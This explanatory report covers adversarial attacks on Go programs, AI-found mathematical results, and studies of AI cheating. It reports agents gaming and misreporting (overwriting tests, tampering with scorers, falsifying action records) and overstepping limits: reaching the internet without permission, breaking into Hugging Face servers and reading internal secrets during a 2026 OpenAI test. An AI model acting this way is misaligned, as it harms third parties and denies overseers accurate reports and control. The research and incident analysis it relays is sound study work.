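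Even so, moves like AlphaGo's are not strongly uncontainable in Arbital's sense, because experts could recognize a good one after seeing it work. But they needed time to study the moves with a program, which Lee could not do during a game.

### How people beat superhuman programs

Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move of his own. He had lost the first three and was behind again when, on move 78, he wedged a white stone between two black ones in the center. AlphaGo's policy network had also given this move a probability of about one in 10,000. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo's mistake was its reply on move 79, but its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70% until around move 87, when the estimate fell sharply. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

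The search formula suggests a likely reason. AlphaGo runs few simulations of moves with a tiny P, so it had probably explored the continuations after Lee's wedge only thinly. This usually kept it from spending time on bad moves, but it also left it unprepared for a good move that it had rated as unlikely.

AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee, and a much stronger program, the open-source KataGo, also proved to have a weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to defeat KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary could use a copy of KataGo's network to work out how KataGo would reply. It still won about 72% of games when KataGo ran ten million simulations for every move.

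The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs can easily beat. It beats KataGo by letting it surround some of the adversary's stones with a ring, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, although a competent human player would see the danger. KataGo then usually loses the game because the captured group is so large.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the study, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023 without a computer's help during play. Other superhuman Go programs have the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack.

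Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training, but a newly trained adversary won 91% of its games against the updated program. Tseng's team also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and a new adversary then won 81% of its games against the final defender. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and an adversary beat it in 78% of games. The defenses generally stopped the attack they were designed for, but new adversaries won with variations of it.

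These results change what "superhuman" means, because KataGo's rating comes from games against opponents who try to play Go well and is little guide to how it will do against an opponent looking for a blind spot. They also give people a way to outmaneuver a stronger system, although Pelrine learned it from a program that had trained against a copy of KataGo. Defenders facing a frontier model would want the same kind of access, which developers can get more easily than anyone else.

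### A conjecture that most mathematicians believed

Mathematics, like Go, has fixed rules and endless possibilities. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points on a flat surface. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. He believed the number could grow only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than that.

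Most people who had worked on the problem shared Erdős's belief, so they spent their time trying to prove it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the model's output, wrote that AI often gets its most surprising results by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed". This is close to what AlphaGo's search did with move 37. The computer scientist Cal Newport, whose comments appear in Marcus, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, didn't think the result meant the model was smarter than mathematicians. He compared the model to software that helps architects design more daring buildings, and noted that people had picked the counterexample out of a long transcript and rewritten it.

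An architect's software does not usually produce the design by itself, so that comparison became harder to defend in October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

### Matrix multiplication

The 2026 result that most clearly contradicted expert opinion concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n grids the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, or eight for 2-by-2 grids. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 grids with seven. A large grid divides into four blocks, which behave like the entries of a 2-by-2 grid, and each block divides into four smaller ones. Using Strassen's method at every level reduces the total to about n^2.81, because 2^2.81 is about 7.

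The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power that any method can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be less than 2, since the answer alone contains n² numbers. By 2024, mathematicians had shown that ω is at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be exactly 2, though they had no proof. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions about exponent two to "a sense of how the world should be".

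The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI published a method that reaches this exponent, and on November 24 it published a proof that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, and ignoring constant factors, n³ is a trillion steps, n^2.25 is a billion and n² is a hundred million. The n² method that many researchers believed possible would therefore take a tenth as many steps as the best possible method at this size, and the gap widens as the matrices grow.

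The faster method came from studying how polynomial multiplication behaves in a theory Strassen had developed. Several mathematicians soon proved the same bound in their own ways. Three of them also showed that this type of argument could never get below 9/4, leaving open whether a completely different argument might.

The November proof closes this gap by assuming that a faster method exists and deriving a contradiction. It uses networks that check whether all the words on a list are different, in which each node reads at most three bits. If a method beat 9/4, these networks could be compressed repeatedly. But a separate argument shows that the networks can't become smaller than a certain minimum, even when many lists are checked together. Enough rounds of compression would take them below that minimum, so the faster method can't exist.

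Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the prospect of proving any exponent above 2 struck Scott Aaronson, who studies the limits of computation, even more than the specific number. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the work must be at least a fixed multiple of n², such as 2.5n², which does not raise the exponent above 2.

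The proof also contained a major result that OpenAI hadn't announced. Two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one of its intermediate steps bears on a question from the early 1970s about how many logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for duplicates. For problems like this, researchers had only shown that the number of gates must grow in proportion to the length of the list. The new bound grows faster. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Zamir told reporters that it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed.

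### Fourier transforms and integer multiplication

A Fourier transform takes a series of measurements, such as samples of a sound, and works out how much of each frequency it contains. With n samples there are n frequencies, and each depends on every sample, so the direct method takes about n² steps. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n steps. For a million samples, log n is about 20, so the fast method takes roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. The algorithm now runs inside every MRI scanner and mobile phone.

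Multiplying large whole numbers is a closely related problem. You can write 23 as 2x + 3 and 14 as x + 4, where x stands for 10. Their product is 2x² + 11x + 12, which is 200 + 110 + 12, or 322. A Fourier transform replaces the digit-by-digit products with one multiplication per frequency, which saves a lot of work when the numbers are long. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that n log n was the best possible speed for multiplying two n-digit numbers, according to UNSW's *David Harvey* (2019). Harvey and van der Hoeven reached that speed 48 years later in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*.

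Six years later, *Integer multiplication is at least as hard as matrix transposition* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2025) gave a reason to think that nobody could go faster. It showed that if transposing a grid (swapping its rows and columns) takes at least about n² log n steps on a Turing machine, a standard theoretical model of a computer, then multiplication takes at least about n log n steps. Nobody had proved the assumption about transposing.

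Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* describes AI-generated algorithms, published by OpenAI on October 6, 2026, that do both jobs in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. In a note on the multiplication algorithm that month, Harvey confirmed that n log n was widely believed to be the best possible. Thezvi relays a summary that calls this "probably the most shocking result" of the release, since very few people would have predicted even a slight improvement.

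In November, OpenAI went much further with the Fourier transform. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof that the minimum number of gates in a linear circuit for the transform is about n times the square root of log n. Each gate in such a circuit forms a weighted sum of two available values. Earlier arguments that n log n gates were necessary all relied on extra restrictions that the new algorithm doesn't satisfy. For example, a 1973 proof by Jacques Morgenstern allowed no weight larger than one.

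| Problem | Direct method | Best known before autumn 2026 | After November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two n-by-n matrices | n³ | About n^2.371 | n^2.25, and no better |
| Fourier transform of n samples | n² | n log n | About n√(log n), and no better |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | n² | n log n | Very slightly better than n log n |

The new Fourier transform showed that experts had been wrong about what was possible, but it does not make computers noticeably faster. For a million samples, the square root of log n is about 4.5, so the new algorithm could be at most four or five times faster. That estimate ignores the time needed to move data and handle very large or delicate constants. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, says that the October algorithm beats the old one only in a "VERY theoretical sense".

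### Clear rules, cheap checks and long searches

Results in Go and mathematics are easy to check, because a finished game has a winner and a proof is either valid or not. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as a reason AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics, since a model can learn from its mistakes when every answer is right or wrong. Five years earlier, one of OpenAI's models scored 55% on a test of basic math problems, slightly below a group of children aged nine to 12.

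Checking can also be automatic. The program Lean verifies every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. Within a day of the November release, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the Fourier proof in about four hours on an Apple computer, according to Maier. Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement to a wrong one, and the checking program rejected it. Errors last longer without such checks. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October because of a sign error had no Lean proofs.

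When results are easy to check, it is worthwhile to try a very large number of things. OpenAI's model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, so most of its attempts led to nothing that OpenAI published. Those failures used up only computing time. An agent trying to break into a company's servers unnoticed couldn't safely fail so often, because each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

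Outside these settings, checking a result may require an experiment. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post on Planet Musings (2026), argues that AI could invent seven new theories of quantum gravity without being able to determine which one describes our universe. He also complains that most of the October papers are so long and hard to read that they "seem pretty useless". Their usefulness may depend on how much time experts spend on them. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying OpenAI's proof of it. By the end of October, she understood it well enough to give talks that traced the innovation to a new way of constructing codes, much as Go players had learned moves that programs found first.

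Matrix multiplication also has no opponent trying to stop the model. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model's finding that it was 9/4 was surprising, but it would have been just as surprising if a person had proved it. Lee did try to stop AlphaGo, but he could only place stones, not change the rules halfway through or switch the program off, and AlphaGo could see the whole board. By contrast, a company defending its servers can disconnect them or change the passwords, and an intruder sees only part of the network. Even Cicero, an AI that negotiated with people in the strategy game Diplomacy, played on a board with fixed rules.

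## Why do AI systems win tests in ways the testers did not intend?

In Go, the score and the goal are the same, but most useful work has no score like that. A company that wants a working program can't measure "working" directly, so it writes tests and counts how many the program passes. Training an AI system to raise that count rewards any method that raises it, including methods that don't make the program work better.

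AI systems can win tests in unintended ways through specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, defined as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when the score is a training reward. In one of the paper's examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing a block is difficult, so the arm flipped the red one over, which left its bottom face on top.

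### How a rising score can hide a worse result

Suppose a designer wants an AI to repair a faulty program. The designer cares about the true value of the repair but can score only how many of ten tests the program passes. A quick patch passes six tests and a careful repair passes eight, and in both cases the true value equals the score. The AI can also overwrite the tests so that they always pass. This scores ten, but its true value is zero because the program is still broken.

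In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each round of training multiplies a strategy's share of the attempts by its score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. At the start, the AI overwrites the tests in one attempt in a thousand.

| Strategy | Score (Y) | True value (X) | Share at the start | After 10 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 6 | 6 | 70% | 11% | Almost 0% |
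| Careful repair | 8 | 8 | 29.9% | 86% | 4% |
| Overwriting the tests | 10 | 0 | 0.1% | 3% | 96% |
| **Average score** | | | 6.6 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| **Average true value** | | | 6.6 | 7.6 | 0.3 |

For the first ten rounds, training does what the designer hoped, as careful repairs replace quick patches. After that, the true value collapses, but the average score keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the score would still see steady improvement. In round 26, overwriting the tests becomes more common than careful repair.

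How quickly an exploit takes over in training depends heavily on how often the AI stumbles on it at first. If the AI overwrote the tests in one attempt in a million, the exploit would need 57 rounds to overtake careful repair, and if it never did so, training would have nothing to reinforce. This may be why real training experiments have had different results. *Steering RL Training* describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, whose trainers rewarded it for solving programming problems but left it able to overwrite the function that checked its answers. Within 80 to 100 training steps, it was cheating in every run. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models in a different setup learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits.

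*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, defines a score as unhackable if raising the expected score can never lower the expected true value. The score in the table fails this test after round ten. The paper proves that when a system can choose any random mixture of behaviors, only trivial scores pass, such as a score that never changes.

A flawed score can work well for years if weaker systems never find a way to exploit it, then fail when a better system does. Krakovna and colleagues argue that describing the task correctly matters more as algorithms improve. Having people judge the results instead of writing a formula doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment with human judges, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

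### Racing boats and falling creatures

The best-known early case is a boat in the video game Coast Runners, which Amodei and Clark described in 2016. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but an agent that starts out steering at random may never reach the finish, so they also gave it points for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

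Intermediate rewards like these don't have to cause trouble. If the designers had added points for progress along the course and subtracted the same number for going backward, a full circle would have earned nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call rewards with this property potential-based, and warn that other kinds can change which strategy is best.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman and colleagues, collects similar stories from experiments in which simulated creatures evolve by mutation and selection. In one, researchers selected creatures for speed and got tall ones that fell over, because falling is a fast way to move. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get over the hiders' walls. The designers hadn't realized their simulated physics allowed this.

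By 2020, Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind had a list of about 60 cases. They put the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's move 37, since in both cases a search found an unexpected way to do what the designers had literally asked for. Unlike AlphaGo's designers, the arm's designers had left out part of what they wanted, but Krakovna and her colleagues say there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of surprise.

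The real world has no simulator bugs, but real tasks also rest on assumptions that nobody thought to check. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic-management AI whose designers assumed that the road network's software had no security holes.

### Language models at the chessboard

A language-model agent can often read and edit files on the computer that runs its test. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told such agents to win at chess against a much stronger program, and some of them changed the stored position of the pieces instead of outplaying the program. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* describes a follow-up with five models and four scenarios, one adapted from the chess test. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often even when the instructions told it not to.

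One objection is that the task invited the cheating. No one can beat a top chess program by fair play, so an agent told to win might reasonably conclude that any method will do. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a later chess experiment by Dean Valentine, whose instructions asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". The cheating rate fell sharply when that one sentence was changed to ask agents to show their ability against other players. So the objection is partly right, and high cheating rates in chess tests reflect the wording as much as the model.

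Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, then built board-game tests that an agent could win honestly. The agent plays chess or Go against another model, starting from a favorable position. A configuration file happens to show how to consult a strong game engine, and using the engine counts as cheating. Grok 4.7 cheated in every game, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93% and GPT-6 Sol in 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did. Every model had the same task, so a badly chosen task can't explain differences that large.

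### Tests that an honest program cannot pass

Judging whether an agent has cheated usually means reading a long record of what it did. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making honest success impossible. It takes two existing sets of programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written descriptions. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The agent is told to follow the description, so it can pass only by disobeying that instruction.

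GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of these impossible tests when the task was to fix a bug in a large piece of real software, but only 2.9% on short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests although the instructions forbade it. Others left the tests alone and wrote programs that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that redefined when two values count as equal.

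Here too, one could object that a contradictory test is a mistake, which a helpful programmer might work around. Zhong and colleagues' results show how much the cheating depended on the instructions. On short problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt. Under the strictest prompt, with instructions to stop and explain any flawed test instead of shaping the code to pass, the rate fell to 1%. For o3, the same change lowered the rate from above 85% to 33%. Strict wording helped much less with real software, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

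Letting agents end the task by asking for a person's help worked better for some models. On the software tasks, GPT-5's cheating dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore seems to have come from having no honest way to finish. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents did worse on ordinary tasks, since programmers learn a lot from seeing which tests fail.

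### When the task is fair and nobody mentions cheating

Phan and colleagues wanted tasks that looked possible, with instructions that made clear from context that honest work was expected. Similarly, a job candidate who copies someone else's answer has cheated even if the interviewer never listed copying as forbidden. Each task contains a planted clue, such as a log file that mentions where to find another candidate's work. The AI system may notice the clue, but it is not allowed to follow it and use that work.

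In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its skill. After a checking program rejected seven of its designs, the model searched for a colleague's files. It wrote in its reasoning that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, but its next action was to open the colleague's file.

Average cheating rates across ten kinds of task ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. A single model's rate could also vary widely by task. GPT-6 Astra never cheated when fixing software, but always did in tasks that required tedious arithmetic without a computer program. Phan and colleagues also tried telling agents "Don't cheat!" or asking them to submit their own work. These reminders often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to do its own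 work. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less than the others.

These figures measure how often an agent takes a shortcut that testers planted, not how often such shortcuts turn up in ordinary work. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that his team first noticed the behavior in a benchmark of freelance jobs that had no planted shortcuts. An agent might, for example, use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

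Testers can also close the loopholes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a 2026 paper by Thaman, found that simple changes to the test environment cut the rate of exploits from about 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%, without making agents less successful at the tasks. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a low rate of cheating on easier tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on difficult ones.

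### Are newer models better or worse?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models that gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, assigned to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

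GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and the highest were Grok 4.7's 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Three models appear in both this comparison and Phan and colleagues' September results, and there is a later version of a fourth.

| Model | Phan and colleagues | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
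| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, then GPT-6.2 Sol | 72% | 1.1% |

Gray Swan's test gives lower rates for the three unchanged models, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.7. The rate for the Sol models fell by a factor of about 65. The difference between the tests is unlikely to explain all of that drop, so OpenAI probably reduced this kind of cheating a great deal between the two versions.

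Even a low rate of cheating can matter. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of its opportunities has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a day with 100 opportunities. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says developers should therefore aim for a rate "very close to 0%".

Results from other tests are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Phan and colleagues found that, on matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer of the planted clues than newer models and also followed fewer of those they found. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes much of the variation to how developers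 train each model. In those tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, slightly more often than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Plausibly, more capable agents find more opportunities to cheat, and their training strongly affects whether they take them.

Rates from different tests are also hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of another cybersecurity benchmark in which 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%, involved cheating. AISI also counts failed attempts, which gives a higher figure for the same behavior. Successful cheating matters more for judging what a model can do. NIST, the US government's standards agency, reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked the models' access to Hugging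 Face, where many benchmarks are stored, their performance fell by about 15%.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

All these tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use teams of agents that build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on such teams, with 20,111 agents in total, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test. The instructions always forbade getting around the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

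Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could read a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who didn't receive it, 4 of 68 cheated.

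Of the agents who saw a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid considers two explanations. Acceptance might act as permission, or the record might show agents a method that works when every honest attempt fails. Both seem to play a part. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. But the second is needed too, since most agents still copied the cheat after the audit had rejected it.

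Catching the cheat didn't stop it from spreading either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate was more effective, provided it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

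Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network cheated in every round on Vaid's orders, and 64 others always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of the remaining 191 agents cheated in the next round and 30% did so three rounds later. The planted cheater can't have caused most of the early cases, because it had only six neighbors, about 3% of the 191. A further experiment points to another cause, because 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test.

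Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. In all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. This might not hold in other settings, since Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's tasks were also all programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. How often a first cheat appears among agents doing real work is still unknown.

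### Which part of this was unpredictable?

Researchers had been writing about this general kind of behavior for two decades, and had a long list of examples, by the time language-model agents began to tamper with their tests. Krakovna and colleagues compare it to the myth of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Phan and colleagues trace the warning about badly chosen AI objectives back to a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom.

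The particular exploit sometimes surprises testers, but not in tests with planted clues, where they chose the shortcut themselves. For the same reason, Phan and colleagues caution that a low score means only that an agent "did not take the opportunities we planted". AISI came across an exploit it hadn't planted when it accidentally made a cybersecurity task impossible by setting it up incorrectly. The agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert but caused no harm. The rules already forbade this route, even if nobody at AISI had imagined it, because they limited the agent to certain systems.

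How often a model will cheat is harder to predict, because small changes in the setup can matter more than the choice of model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of Phan and colleagues' tests when it ran in Meta's own agent software, and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative. In Vaid's networks, cheating spread on one problem, but on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A measured rate is therefore a good forecast only for very similar setups.

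It is hard to measure how often models cheat. AISI found that models, when asked, described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive, and says some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding. When Zhong and colleagues used other language models as monitors, the monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on larger software projects. If a monitor catches 42% of cases and raises no false alarms, the true rate is about 2.4 times the measured rate.

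## What have AI agents done that their developers did not expect?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI, and OpenAI took nine days to learn that the agents were its own. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since confirmed smaller break-ins by their models. In each case, the developer may or may not have foreseen that kind of act, or that particular act, and the system may have outwitted people or just used a gap they had left.

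### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called the flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). On July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help on an internal service that other agents could reach. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board, and some agents had found a way onto the internet.

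They broke into Hugging Face on July 11. By July 13, they had run their own code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and seen some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's network started an investigation, which on July 20 linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI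 told the public on July 21.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never planned to release it.

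Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board. But of the 533 agents active there as the attack took off, more than 90% joined in.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI first said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal test solutions (OpenAI (2026)). The outside investigators concluded that most of them attacked it to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal it. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag.

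Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Agents could have more than one reason, and the system found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting it on the first night. Someone who knew the scoring rule and assumed the agents would maximize their score would have predicted a quick cheat and no attack. To predict the attack, that person would also have needed to know what the agents mistakenly believed about the scorer.

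The agents aimed most of their deception at the same scorer. At least 20% of them showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of which were small tests. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent sent Hugging Face a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description.

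That is only partly reassuring, because the falsified entries appeared in the transcripts the investigators were reading, so techniques meant for a scorer could also mislead a person. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have.

Many agents recognized that they were doing something they weren't allowed to do. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because its instructions didn't cover attacking real companies, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorization. A few refused to take part. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did. Cheating spread similarly in Vaid's experiments, but in this case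 the agents had set up the team themselves.

### Warnings in May and June

On May 12, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left the first note on the internal service, asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note the next day and began leaving their own. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI did not understand what had happened until ten weeks after the first note.

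On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI's security team found signs of a serious compromise, took the service offline and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders of the response did not realize that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

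OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. Somebody knew about each of these, but nobody had put the three together. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to be persistent, and one of its teams had seen the message board in May.

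The impossible tasks seem to have strongly influenced how agents used the board. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to find the board and use it.

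### What training had rewarded

OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training records. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original anyway, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of parts of the system that the task didn't cover, changed the time and earned the reward.

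Rewards like these reinforce specification gaming. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model. Unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this came from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

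The evidence that training contributed to the attack is strong but indirect. OpenAI did not train a second copy of the model without these rewards to see whether it would behave better, and says only that the rewards "may have contributed". Still, the model's behavior in July continued a trend already visible in its training records. OpenAI noticed the trend only when it searched those records afterwards, with monitoring tools it had improved using what it knew about the attack.

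OpenAI concluded that, without adequate safeguards, its models could now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. It called the incident a "warning shot", shut down the research model and put its largest planned training run on hold. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests, but the June alert shows that somebody would still have had to stop the test.

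### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On July 30 it reported three break-ins, and it later found a fourth, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In all four incidents, Claude was doing a hacking exercise built by an outside company, Irregular. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

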